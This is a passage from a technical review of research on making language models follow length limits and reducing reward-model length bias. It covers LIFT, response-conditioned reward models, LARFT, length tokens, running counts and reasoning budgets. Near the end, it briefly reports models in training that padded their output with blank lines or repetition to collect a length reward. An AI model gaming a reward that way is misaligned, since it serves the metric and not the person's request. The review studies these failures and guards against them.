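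Every limit in the main training data uses the template shown above, which comes before the request. Users phrase limits in many ways and often put them at the end. Yuan and colleagues tested other wordings with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. It includes 22 upper limits in words and 22 in sentences. Llama-3-8B-Base violated 63.6% of the word limits after DPO and 16.7% after LIFT. For the sentence limits, the rates were 48.5% and 22.7%. LIFT thus helped the model follow limits in new wordings and in sentences, a unit it had not trained on. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved much less, from 31.8% to 25.8% on word limits, a difference of one or two prompts.

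In the EMNLP version, Yuan and colleagues also apply LIFT to minimum lengths, using "at least" in the instruction. On AlpacaEval prompts with a minimum, the violation rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 19.8% after DPO and 3.2% after LIFT. On the 36 IFEval prompts with a minimum, the rate was 30.6% after DPO and 19.4% after LIFT. Yuan and colleagues do not explain whether they trained this model on minimums alone or on upper limits as well, so the result does not show that learning one kind of limit helps with the other.

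Exact targets, ranges, and limits in characters or tokens remain untested. An exact target would need a different rule for choosing the winner, since an existing answer will seldom have the right number of words. The training data and both length-instructed benchmarks use only the first message of a conversation, so the experiments did not test whether a model would still keep to a limit several messages after the user set it.

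## Training on one answer and two prompts

LIFT compares two answers to the same prompt. A model trained this way can learn to give a short answer whatever the limit, and can keep its length bias on prompts without one. Cai and colleagues (ICLR 2026) instead hold the answer fixed and train the model to tell which of two prompts the answer suits better. They report that this teaches a model to follow length limits and also reduces its length bias on prompts that state none.

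### Scores that hardly depend on the prompt

Cai and colleagues first tested ordinary reward models trained on pairs from OpenAssistant, the dataset behind LIFT. They ran the models on held-out pairs in three ways: with the original prompt, with the words "empty prompt" in its place, and with a prompt from another conversation. A reward model that judges how well an answer meets the request should do much worse without the request. The table shows how often four of the six models picked the answer that people chose.

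| Reward model | Original prompt | Blank prompt | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 62.8% | 65.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 62.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 56.3% | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.9% | 58.2% | 56.3% |

Removing the prompt made little difference, and Llama-3.1-8B-Base did better without it. Each of the six models picked the same answer with and without the prompt in 88 to 92% of pairs. A program that always picked the longer answer would have been right in 59.8% of the pairs, about as often as these models were.

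The blank prompt alone doesn't show that length drives the scores, since some answers are recognisably clearer or better written even without the request. The breakdown by length is more direct evidence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the chosen answer 88% of the time when it was at least 100 words longer than the rejected one, and 18% of the time when it was at least 100 words shorter, though the 18% probably comes from very few pairs.

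Cai and colleagues then tested whether the reward models could apply a stated limit. They took two versions of a chosen answer, alike in meaning but different in length, and set the limit so that only one complied. The six models picked the compliant version 49 to 53% of the time.

The meaning of this result depends on whether the test included minimum lengths as well as upper limits. The paper's appendix describes the test with upper limits. If those were the only kind, a model that always favoured the longer version would score 0%, and a score of 50% would suggest that length had little influence. If half the limits were minimums, the same model would get only those right and score 50%, regardless of what the limits were. The second possibility fits the other results better.

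### Two comparisons with the answer held fixed

Cai and colleagues' remedy is the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model. The standard formula gives the probability that one answer beats another for a given prompt. They use the same formula for the probability that one prompt beats another for a given answer. They build two new comparisons from each ordinary preference pair, which has a request $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

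The broken-limit comparison takes the chosen answer and adds a limit that it breaks, which gives a new prompt $x_{\text{broken}}$. The label says that the answer suits the plain request better:

$$P(x \succ x_{\text{broken}} \mid y_w) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x_{\text{broken}},y_w)\big)$$

The met-limit comparison takes the rejected answer and adds a limit that it meets, which gives $x_{\text{met}}$. Here the label says that the answer suits the prompt with the limit better:

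$$P(x_{\text{met}} \succ x \mid y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x_{\text{met}},y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training minimises the usual $-\log$ of these probabilities, together with the loss on the original pairs. The resulting reward model is called Rc-RM.

Take the pair from the LIFT example, in which raters preferred an answer of 250 words to one of 120.

| Comparison | Answer | Prompt it suits better | Prompt it suits worse |
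|---|---|---|---|
| Broken limit | Chosen, 250 words | Request alone | Request with "180 words or less" |
| Met limit | Rejected, 120 words | Request with "180 words or less" | Request alone |

Suppose the reward model gives a bonus of $w$ per word. In the original pair, the bonus adds $250w - 120w = 130w$ to the chosen answer's lead, so a positive $w$ helps the model predict the verdict. The broken-limit and met-limit comparisons each have the same answer on both sides, so the bonus adds $250w - 250w = 0$ in the first and $120w - 120w = 0$ in the second. A general bonus for length therefore cannot lower the loss on either comparison.

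A subtler rule, that long answers suit plain requests and short answers suit requests with a limit, would get both rows of the table right. It fails when the chosen answer is the shorter one. If raters had preferred the 120-word answer, the added limits could be "80 words or less" for that answer and "300 words or less" for the 250-word one. The 120-word answer would then suit the plain request, and the 250-word answer would suit the request with a limit. But chosen answers are longer in about 60% of pairs, so the rule would still be right more often than not.

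A model could still use another shortcut, which is to recognise chosen answers. The plain request always wins for a chosen answer and always loses for a rejected one, so such a model would predict every label without counting words. The limit test can expose this because both versions in that test come from the same chosen answer.

### Whether anyone holds these preferences

No rater chose between two prompts for the same answer. The broken-limit label is still easy to defend, since a 250-word answer suits an open request better than one capped at 180 words. The met-limit label is harder to justify. A limit makes the 120-word answer more acceptable if raters rejected it for being too brief, but not if they rejected it for being wrong. Cai and colleagues reason that an answer which satisfies both a request and a length limit should score higher than one that only has a request to satisfy,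 but this is more a scoring convention than a preference anyone holds.

Ordinary preference data cannot show whether the convention is right. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt would not change the probability of any of their verdicts. Their comparisons therefore cannot determine whether an answer should score higher under one prompt than another.

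The two labels make more sense together. Let $x'$ be the request with "180 words or less", which the chosen answer breaks and the rejected answer meets. The labels say that $r(x,y_w) > r(x',y_w)$ and $r(x',y_l) > r(x,y_l)$. Adding these and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) \;>\; r(x',y_w) - r(x',y_l)$$

Any constant attached to a prompt cancels, leaving the claim that the longer answer's lead should shrink when the prompt sets a length limit that the answer exceeds. Most people would accept this claim, and it is weaker than LIFT's, which requires the lead to become negative. LIFT trains the model to rank an answer that raters rejected above the one they chose, while the response-conditioned comparisons never rank the two answers against each other.

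### Results for reward models

To measure length bias on prompts with no length limit, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each held-out pair twice, so that the better answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. A model that always picks the longer answer therefore scores exactly 50%. The comparison method, ODIN, adds terms to the reward model's training loss to separate length from quality. The last column gives Rc-RM's accuracy on the limit test, where the ordinary models were at chance.

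| Reward model | Ordinary | ODIN | Rc-RM | Rc-RM, limit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 54.3% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 59.0% | 60.4% | 70.5% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% | 93.3% |

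Rc-RM scored 10 to 17 points higher than the ordinary reward model and beat ODIN in every comparison. It also learned to apply length limits, not just to recognise chosen answers.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the columns may come from different versions of the test. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ordinary model's 55.59% and ODIN's 60.90% match 209 and 229 correct out of 376. Rc-RM's 72.44% matches no whole number out of 376, but it matches 226 out of 312. If Rc-RM was tested on a smaller set of pairs, that set may also have been easier or harder.

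Two other experiments in the paper don't have this problem, since all their scores are consistent with a test of 312 pairs. Rc-RM beat the ordinary reward model by 9 points with the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 14 with the Instruct version, and it beat ODIN by 6.4 and 1.6 points respectively. When Cai and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues instead, the gains over the ordinary reward model fell to 2.6, 2.9 and 6.1 points, and Rc-RM's lead over ODIN on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.3 points, or one pair. The improvement looks real, but much of its size seems to depend on the training data.

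GPT-4o both wrote the new versions and judged whether each was as good as the original, so the test depends on its idea of equal quality. To lengthen a rejected answer, GPT-4o followed an instruction to "add relevant details or elaborations". Those details could make the answer better, in which case a reward model that scores it higher isn't showing bias. As a check, 20 volunteers judged ten pairs each, with instructions to ignore length and format, and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. That is good support for the labels, but readers who didn't ignore length might still find some of the longer versions more helpful.

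Cai and colleagues rewrote chosen answers at three lengths. On these rewrites, the scores of the ordinary model and the LIFT-plus models rose with length. ODIN's scores went up and down, and Rc-RM's stayed closest to flat.

Both comparisons were necessary. The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on the original pairs alone, with either comparison added, and with both added.

| Training data | Length-balanced pairs | Limit test |
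|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 55.6% | 49.0% |
| With broken-limit comparisons | 52.1% | 33.7% |
| With met-limit comparisons | 58.5% | 37.2% |
| With both | 72.4% | 93.3% |

With broken-limit comparisons alone, the prompt that states a limit always loses, so a model can satisfy every label by learning a lower prompt constant whenever the prompt states a limit. Cai and colleagues found this shortcut in a model that gave an answer a lower score under a limit even when the answer complied. Met-limit comparisons alone allow a similar shortcut, since the prompt with a limit always wins. The model has to check the answer's length against the limit only when it is trained on both kinds of comparison.

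Another test raised the word limit in steps, from 20 words below the length of the shorter of two answers to 20 words above the length of the longer. The gap between the answers' scores should widen while only the shorter one complies, then return to its starting value once both do. Rc-RM's gap returned to that value, but the gap for a reward model trained on LIFT-plus data settled at a different one, which suggests that the mere presence of a limit still affected its scores.

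### Results for models that write answers

To test whether better reward models lead to better answers, Cai and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct against each type of reward model. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval prompts, with no length limit stated.

| Reward model used in training | Win rate | Average words |
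|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1.5B | 38.3% | 671 |
| ODIN, 1.5B | 41.6% | 343 |
| Rc-RM, 1.5B | 44.1% | 308 |
| Ordinary, 7B | 40.3% | 597 |
| ODIN, 7B | 45.0% | 336 |
| Rc-RM, 7B | 49.3% | 277 |

The answers with Rc-RM were less than half as long as those with the ordinary reward model, and they won more often. The GPT-4o comparisons could end in a tie, so a win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that training made the model worse.

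The method also has a DPO version, Rc-DPO. Its derivation follows DPO's, but starts from an unusual objective in which the model writes a prompt to fit a given answer. In the best solution, the reward depends on $\pi(x \mid y)$, the probability of the prompt given the answer. Language models don't compute this directly, so Cai and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to replace it with $\pi(x,y)$, the probability of the prompt and answer together. The remaining factor depends only on the answer and cancels. The score that enters each comparison is then

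$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y)} = \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The last term is the ordinary DPO score. The term before it depends only on the prompt, so the model can lower part of its loss by changing the probability it assigns to the words "180 words or less", which doesn't improve its answers. The two comparisons push this term in opposite directions, which is another reason to use both. The derivation also doesn't prove that the model will write the best answers, because an assistant writes answers to prompts and not the reverse. The evidence for Rc-DPO therefore has to come from experiments.

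The next table gives the win rate against the model before preference training, again on AlpacaEval prompts without a limit, and the average number of words.

| Model | DPO | LIFT-plus | R-DPO | Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 33.5%, 517 words | 31.7%, 184 words | 40.4%, 583 words | 45.4%, 208 words |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.4%, 261 words | 25.7%, 196 words | 34.2%, 235 words | 44.6%, 228 words |
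| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 46.3%, 436 words | 40.2%, 158 words | 49.1%, 466 words | 58.1%, 202 words |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.5%, 248 words | 47.9%, 154 words | 42.6%, 216 words | 64.3%, 205 words |

Rc-DPO won most often with all four models. The judge's instructions favoured methods that shorten answers, because they said to value conciseness and mark down redundancy. But LIFT-plus produced the shortest answers and did worst with three of the models. With the two Instruct models, R-DPO and Rc-DPO produced answers of similar length, yet Rc-DPO's win rate was 10 and 22 points higher, so word count can't explain the difference.

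The shorter answers are weaker evidence that the length bias has gone, because a model with the opposite bias would also write short answers. In *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes another correction for biased preference data, R-DPO removed 77 to 89% of the extra length that ordinary DPO had added, but its penalty reversed the bias, and the model then preferred the shorter answer on the test pairs. The flat scores of Rc-RM suggest that the bias has gone from the reward models, but Cai and colleagues report no such test for the DPO models.

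When the prompt did state an upper limit, Qwen2.5-7B-Base complied on 82% of prompts after Rc-DPO and Llama-3.1-8B-Base on 95%, up from 6% and 14% after ordinary DPO. The two Instruct models complied every time after Rc-DPO, up from 90% and 88%. All four models met minimum lengths at least 97% of the time, though two had already done so after ordinary DPO.

Rc-DPO also avoided the very short answers that LIFT-plus produced. But the Instruct models trained with it averaged only 108 and 90 words under limits that averaged 180, leaving 40 to 50% of the space unused, compared with 10 to 20% for the LIFT models that Yuan and colleagues trained. Their answers still beat those of the original Instruct models on 51% and 65% of prompts under the same limits. Exceeding the limit was not an automatic loss in this comparison, so these figures aren't comparable with the length-instructed win rate.

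### Whether LIFT lowers quality

Cai and colleagues say that LIFT improves compliance but lowers quality, because some of its training pairs reward the answer that raters rejected. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports no loss of quality on ordinary prompts. The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method tested | LIFT, upper limits | LIFT-plus, upper and lower limits |
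| Preference data | OpenAssistant, 3,200 original pairs | OpenAssistant, a similar sample split between fine-tuning and preference training |
| Models | Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | The same model before preference training |
| Judge | GPT-4, AlpacaEval set-up | GPT-4o, told to value conciseness |

Both sets of results are more mixed than the papers' own summaries of them. Compared with ordinary DPO, LIFT-plus lowered the win rate by 1.9, 2.7 and 6.2 points on three models and raised it by 5.4 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With about 800 prompts, the two smallest changes could be chance, and the two larger ones are in opposite directions. Yuan and colleagues' unadjusted win rates also rose for two models and fell for two.

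The results for reward models are similar. Cai and colleagues took the LIFT-plus pairs in which only one answer meets the length limit and split them by whether the limit reverses the raters' verdict. They also made a third set whose prompts contain a limit but no request. They trained four reward models on each set. Accuracy on the length-balanced pairs was higher than the ordinary reward model's in six of the 12 cases and lower in the other six. The largest drops were on Llama-3.1-8B-Base, where accuracy fell from 59.0% to 51.3% with reversed pairs and to 50.3% with no request in the prompt. The no-request set contains no reversed verdicts, so reversal can't be the only cause of the drops.

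Results on that set also suggest that a model needs to understand very little to follow a limit. Reward models trained on it scored 86 to 91% on the limit test, about as high as those trained with real requests. During training, accuracy on limits rose quickly, while accuracy on content rose slowly and then fell once the models had mastered limits. Yuan and colleagues selected copies by win rate, which would tend to discard one that had lost too much accuracy on content.

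The evidence against LIFT is strongest for the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, where LIFT-plus lowered content accuracy for all three reward models, by 0.6 to 5.1 points. The strongest counterexample is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on OpenAssistant, where LIFT-plus raised content accuracy from 58.0% to 68.9%, while accuracy on length limits reached only 67.6%. Cai and colleagues call this result unreasonable and suspect a cause specific to that model.

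LIFT-plus can therefore damage quality, sometimes badly, but the experiments don't show that LIFT necessarily does. No one has yet compared LIFT, with its original method of selecting copies, to Rc-DPO on the same models with the same judge.

### Does learning limits reduce the bias elsewhere?

The main claim is that a model which learns explicit length limits will favour longer responses less when the prompt states no limit. LIFT-plus is a useful control. Reward models trained on its data learned the limits about as well as Rc-RM did (84 to 95% accuracy across six models, against 85 to 93%), but their scores still rose with length when the prompt stated no limit. Learning to apply limits is evidently not enough to reduce the bias. If Rc-RM's bias fell, the cause must be the form of its comparisons.

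Response-conditioned comparisons could improve accuracy on plain requests even if the model learned nothing general about length. Each one includes the plain request. The broken-limit comparison raises the chosen answer's score under that request, and the met-limit comparison lowers the rejected answer's score. The new data therefore partly repeat the raters' original preference, in a form where a bonus for length doesn't help.

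A control experiment could separate the two explanations. It would keep the comparisons but replace the length limits with an unrelated instruction that a program can check, such as a ban on a certain letter. If length bias fell as much as before, the length limits would not be the cause. The closest experiment in the paper applies the method to format bias in multiple-choice questions, with format requirements in place of length limits. Accuracy rose by 3 to 7 points on three models, while training on two answers per prompt, as in LIFT, lowered it slightly on all three. This again suggests that the form of the comparison matters, but the experiment doesn't test whether instructions about one trait reduce a bias toward another.

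The models and the dataset are also small. The test percentages imply 368 held-out pairs, or a tenth of the data, which leaves about 2,300 pairs for training each reward model. The ordinary reward models learned little from these pairs except to prefer length, which makes a large improvement easier to achieve. Cai and colleagues reportedly added Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B in the conference version, with gains of 10 and 16 points on the length-balanced pairs. The 14-billion-parameter model started from 65.6%, so the benefit doesn't seem confined to the weakest reward models. None of these experiments covers newer reward models like those that penalise length on maths problems, where reducing the bias would mean scoring long answers higher.

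No independent team appears to have replicated the result. Zhao and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, have since developed a different correction that fits a curve to the relation between length and reward and removes that relation from the score. They judge the new correction by length-controlled win rate, but their results don't show whether the response-conditioned method would do well on that measure.

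## Training models to track and hit a stated length

Preference pairs teach a model which of two finished answers suits a length limit. But to write exactly 200 words, a model also has to track how many it has written so far, and comparing finished answers trains this only indirectly. Since a program can measure length exactly, researchers have also trained models directly on length by rewarding them for landing close to the target, marking the target with a special token, or showing them a running word count as they write.

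### Why models miscount

After each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including one that ends the answer. No part of this process explicitly counts words. To finish at 200 words, the model has to work out how much it has written from the text so far, estimate how much it still has to say, and begin its last sentence at the right point. If every sentence has 20 words, even a model that counts perfectly can miss a target by 10 words unless it plans a shorter or longer last sentence.

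Hitting a word count is harder because a model can't convert tokens to words at a fixed rate. A common word is usually one token, but a long or rare one may be several. Ordinary training also doesn't specifically reward ending at the right length, as *Ruler* notes.

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can estimate the length of their own writing. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B summarise US government reports in 100 to 400 tokens, then asked each model how long its summaries were. The estimates got worse as the summaries got longer, whether length was measured in tokens, words or sentences. The Llama model estimated words much better than tokens, and it also followed word targets better, missing them by 33 words on average, compared with 109 tokens for token targets. Estimating length and hitting a target length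 seem to be related, although this doesn't show that better counting would make models hit their targets.

A model that wrongly estimates the length of its answer may still have information about that length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. On GSM8K maths problems, a probe that read Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the prompt predicted the answer's length with an average error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. A formula based only on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of this improvement, so part of the prediction comes from obvious features of the question.

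The forecast also changes as the model writes. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, the predicted number of remaining tokens jumped by 73 on average, though the probe may have been reacting partly to the word itself. Merzouk and colleagues could also lengthen or shorten Llama's answers by shifting its activations along the direction the probe found. Models therefore seem to form a rough forecast of their response length that affects what they write. But none of the natural-language prompts in these tests stated a length, and an average error of around 40 tokens is too large to control length precisely.

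Newer and larger models have a similar weakness with long inputs. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which three models estimated how many tokens their prompt contained. GPT-5.4 came closest, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet tended to guess too low. For longer prompts, the models kept giving the same few figures, such as 6,200 or 9,800 tokens. Their estimates improved when the prompt included a token count partway through, especially one near the end.

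### Rewarding the measured length

In *LARFT*, Zhang and colleagues train models by reinforcement learning with a reward that a program computes from the word count. For an answer of $L$ words and a target of $n$, the reward is

$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|L-n|}{n}\right)$$

With a 200-word target, a 230-word answer scores 0.85. An empty answer scores 0, as does one of 400 words or more.

The model writes four answers to each prompt. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This can reinforce answers that miss the target length badly. Suppose the target is 200 words and the four answers are 300, 340, 360 and 380 words long. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with an average of 0.275, so training makes the 300-word and 340-word answers more likely even though both are far too long.

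LARFT adds a counting exercise that makes use of such failures. It gives the model its own answer back, asks how many words the text contains, and trains it to reply with the program's count. An answer that missed its target by 180 words is still a perfectly good text for practising counting. The total loss at training step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{count}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{2}\left[1+\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right]$$

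The weight $\lambda_t$ starts at 0.01 and falls to zero, so the model practises counting mostly early on and concentrates on the reward later.

Zhang and colleagues trained four models on 8,732 prompts in English and Chinese, with exact targets from 10 to 4,000 words. The table compares the original models with versions trained with the reward alone and versions trained with LARFT. The average miss, measured on LIFEBench, is a percentage of the stated length. The quality scores are DeepSeek-V3's ratings out of 100 for long texts from a different benchmark, LongBench-Write.

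| Model | Average miss: original | Reward alone | LARFT | Quality: original | Reward alone | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.8% | 30.7% | 20.0% | 68.5 | 69.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 17.2% | 10.8% | 78.6 | 75.7 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.7% | 22.3% | 18.0% | 48.9 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% | 19.7% | 12.7% | 62.9 | 58.9 | 62.4 |

Training with the reward alone made all four models more accurate at hitting the stated length but lowered the quality of three models' responses. LARFT improved accuracy further, and quality rose for three models and barely changed for the fourth. Some of that rise may come from longer responses, since one of the judge's six criteria is breadth and depth. If the original models fell short of long targets, as models usually do, versions that reach those targets have an advantage on that criterion.

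The paper also reports LIFEBench Length Scores, but these are not comparable with LIFEBench's own. In 26 of the 28 rows of results, the score equals $100\,e^{-2d}$, where $d$ is the average miss in length. LIFEBench instead scores each answer separately and penalises answers that are too short more than those that are too long.

The counting exercise did little by itself. Training Llama-3.2-3B only to count moved its Length Score from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5-3B went from 46.0 to 46.8. Counting practice followed by the reward scored 3.9 points higher on average than the reward alone, and doing both together added another 3.0. Better counting seems to help only when the model also practises using the count. The schedule for weighting the counting exercise also mattered, since keeping the weight constant lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 80.6 to 73.4, not much above the 70.9 it reached with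 the reward alone.

Fine-tuning on example answers of the requested length made all four models less accurate on LIFEBench. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model can't learn the limits of an acceptable length if it never sees an answer of the wrong length. That would also explain why fine-tuning on winning answers failed before LIFT's preference training.

Training on length can damage other skills. Zhang and colleagues report that LARFT lowered scores on knowledge and reasoning tests by at most 2.02 points, but their results show Llama-3.1-8B falling from 82.5% to 74.5% on GSM8K. It fell to 74.2% when trained with the reward alone, so the counting exercise is probably not responsible. Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly on GSM8K.

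The training targets were also known to suit their requests, because Zhang and colleagues took them from the lengths of existing answers to those requests. The model's task is harder when a user asks for 1,000 words on a question that needs 50.

### Marking the length with a special token

An older approach adds new tokens to the model's vocabulary, each standing for a length. *Ruler* uses nine, from 10 words to more than 800. A program builds the training data by counting the words in existing answers and keeping those close to one of the nine lengths. It then puts the matching token in front of each answer, so an answer of 145 to 154 words gets the 150-word token. Through ordinary next-token prediction, the model learns what kind of answer follows each token. When a user states a length, the program converts it into the matching token and places that token at the start of the answer.

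Training with *Ruler*'s length tokens raised the share of answers that met its stricter tolerance by an average of 28 percentage points across six models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. The baselines were the developers' own chat versions, which had different training data, so the tokens may not account for all of the gain. The method also depends on having enough examples. Only 497 of the 121,229 training answers were near 700 words, and in a second test, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that met the looser tolerance for that target fell from 25.5% to 14.5% after training.

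Nine tokens are also too few for arbitrary targets. When Zhang and colleagues used *Ruler*'s method to train four models on their own data, with targets up to 4,000 words, all four became less accurate on LIFEBench. Qwen2.5-7B's average deviation from the target length grew from 31% to 57%.

*Ruler* tested for side effects on six standard benchmarks and found mostly small changes, but the benchmarks have short or multiple-choice answers, so they are weak evidence about the quality of longer writing.

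### Showing the model its running count

Xiao and colleagues leave the counting to a program:

1. The prompt states the target and explains that a count will appear in the text.
2. The model writes to the end of a sentence, where the program pauses it.
3. The program counts everything written so far and inserts the number.
4. The model continues with the number in view, until it ends the answer.

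This method needs no training, and switching from words to tokens or sentences only requires a different counting function. It resembles Xie and Lee's experiment in which GPT-4.1 printed a countdown before every word, but here the model doesn't have to keep count. Placing the counts between sentences also seems to matter. With Xiao and colleagues' reconstruction of Markergen, an earlier system that inserts counts within sentences, the quality rating of Llama's summaries with word targets fell from 4.81 to 3.54. With counts between sentences, it fell only to 4.72.

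The method raised the share of Qwen3-8B's government report summaries that were within 10 words of the target from 6% to 48%, while quality hardly changed (4.95 to 4.93). The next table shows the results for word targets of 100 to 400 on ELI5, a set of general questions that call for a long answer. DeepSeek-V3 rated the quality.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: within 10 words | Average miss, words | Quality | Llama-3.1-8B: within 10 words | Average miss, words | Quality |
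|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 14.7% | 46 | 8.06 | 9.8% | 40 | 7.45 |
| Fine-tuning | 24.9% | 28 | 8.08 | 19.1% | 29 | 7.46 |
| *Ruler*'s length tokens | 34.6% | 21 | 6.70 | 29.5% | 27 | 6.10 |
| Running count | 56.3% | 21 | 7.50 | 44.5% | 16 | 7.33 |
| Running count and fine-tuning | 53.9% | 14 | 8.07 | 52.5% | 15 | 7.40 |

The length tokens improved length accuracy but clearly reduced quality. The running count was more accurate and reduced quality less, and fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the lost quality. To make the fine-tuning data, Xiao and colleagues had the model answer with a random target length, then changed the stated target to within a few words of the answer's actual length, so that every answer became an example of near-perfect compliance. They did not filter the answers for quality.

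Fine-tuning reduced how often Llama wrote exactly the right number of sentences, from 96% of the time with the running count alone to 44%. The approach could also slow servers down, because they usually generate many answers at once and would have to pause each one after every sentence.

### Padding and stopping early

A word count is the same every time and anyone can check it, whereas the length preference of a reward model or AI judge comes from its training data and can vary between tasks. But a word count doesn't measure content. By LARFT's formula alone, the word "very" repeated 200 times or an essay that breaks off at its 200th word would earn the full reward for a 200-word target.

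*Chart-RVR* (2025) describes training models to reason about charts, with a reward for longer reasoning. Some models filled the space with blank lines or repetition, usually early in training, and training could then collapse without recovering. To prevent this, the training gave no reward to text with more than five line breaks in a row. It also gave half the reward at 100 tokens and the rest at a higher threshold, so that length grew gradually. LARFT guards against repetition by discarding answers with too much of it before computing the reward.

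The running count can have a similar effect without any training. Xiao and colleagues report that on ELI5 it sometimes "blindly reaches the target length", lowering quality. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B with token targets, where the quality rating fell from 7.83 to 6.78. With the count, the share of answers within 10 tokens of the target rose from 9% to 37%, but the average miss stayed at about 60 tokens. The other answers must therefore have missed by more than before, by at least 91 tokens on average compared with at most 66.

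Training therefore needs a separate score for quality, but that score can bring length bias back. *How2Everything* (2026) trains models to write step-by-step instructions, using a quality score and a reward for staying close to a reference answer's length. In preliminary runs without the length reward, Qwen3-8B's answers grew to 1.53 times the reference length and scored 67.0 for quality. With the length reward, they returned to the reference length and scored 48.6. *How2Everything* treats the increase as exploitation of the scorer, though longer instructions may also be more complete.

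Adding the quality and length scores creates another problem, because a model can trade one for the other. Suppose both run from 0 to 1 and the target is 200 words. An answer with a quality of 0.5 and exactly 200 words totals 1.5, while a better answer with a quality of 0.7 and 260 words totals only 1.4, because its length score drops to 0.7. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) avoids this by using quality alone to decide which answers training makes more likely, then giving the shorter ones among them an extra boost. This method aims for brevity rather than a stated length, but the same rule could apply to answers close to a target.

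### Budgets fixed during training

A developer can also leave length out of the prompt and build a budget into the model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, do this for maths problems. They choose a budget of $B$ tokens and replace the reward $r$ for an answer of $L$ tokens with

$$r - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \frac{L-B}{B}\right)$$

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 3,000 is 50% over. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, its reward drops from 1 to 0.85, while a correct answer within the budget keeps a reward of 1. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises if the average length was over the budget and falls if it was under. The budget therefore applies to the average, so hard problems can take more tokens than easy ones.

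The zero in the formula prevents a reward for stopping early. Liu and colleagues also tried a version without the zero, which rewarded the model for each token under the budget. Early in training, that model collapsed into extremely short, degenerate answers, and its accuracy dropped sharply.

Training with a 2,000-token budget cut DeepScaleR-1.5B's average answer from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, and its accuracy on four maths benchmarks fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. With a 1,000-token budget, answers averaged 1,643 tokens and accuracy was 47.1%. Each budget required its own training run, so a user who wants a fuller answer can't change the budget of the finished model. The budget also doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will be short. Liu and colleagues list the lack of prompt-specific budgets as a limitation.

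Reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer, can instead take a budget from the prompt. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) added "Think for $n$ tokens" to maths problems, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.0003 for each token above or below $n$, so a correct answer that misses by 1,000 tokens still earns 0.7. A second version, for maximum budgets, multiplies correctness by a length score, so a wrong answer earns nothing however well it fits. The average length came within about 3% of the target on maths but missed by 20 to 40% on other subjects. These figures understate how far individual answers miss, because answers that are too long offset those that are too short. Accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained without length control.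 In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the maximum-budget version scored 45.4% with 2,231 tokens, about five points below LACONIC at a similar length, which may be partly because it has to meet many budgets instead of one. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using the same two rewards at a larger scale, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

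## What length to give when none is stated

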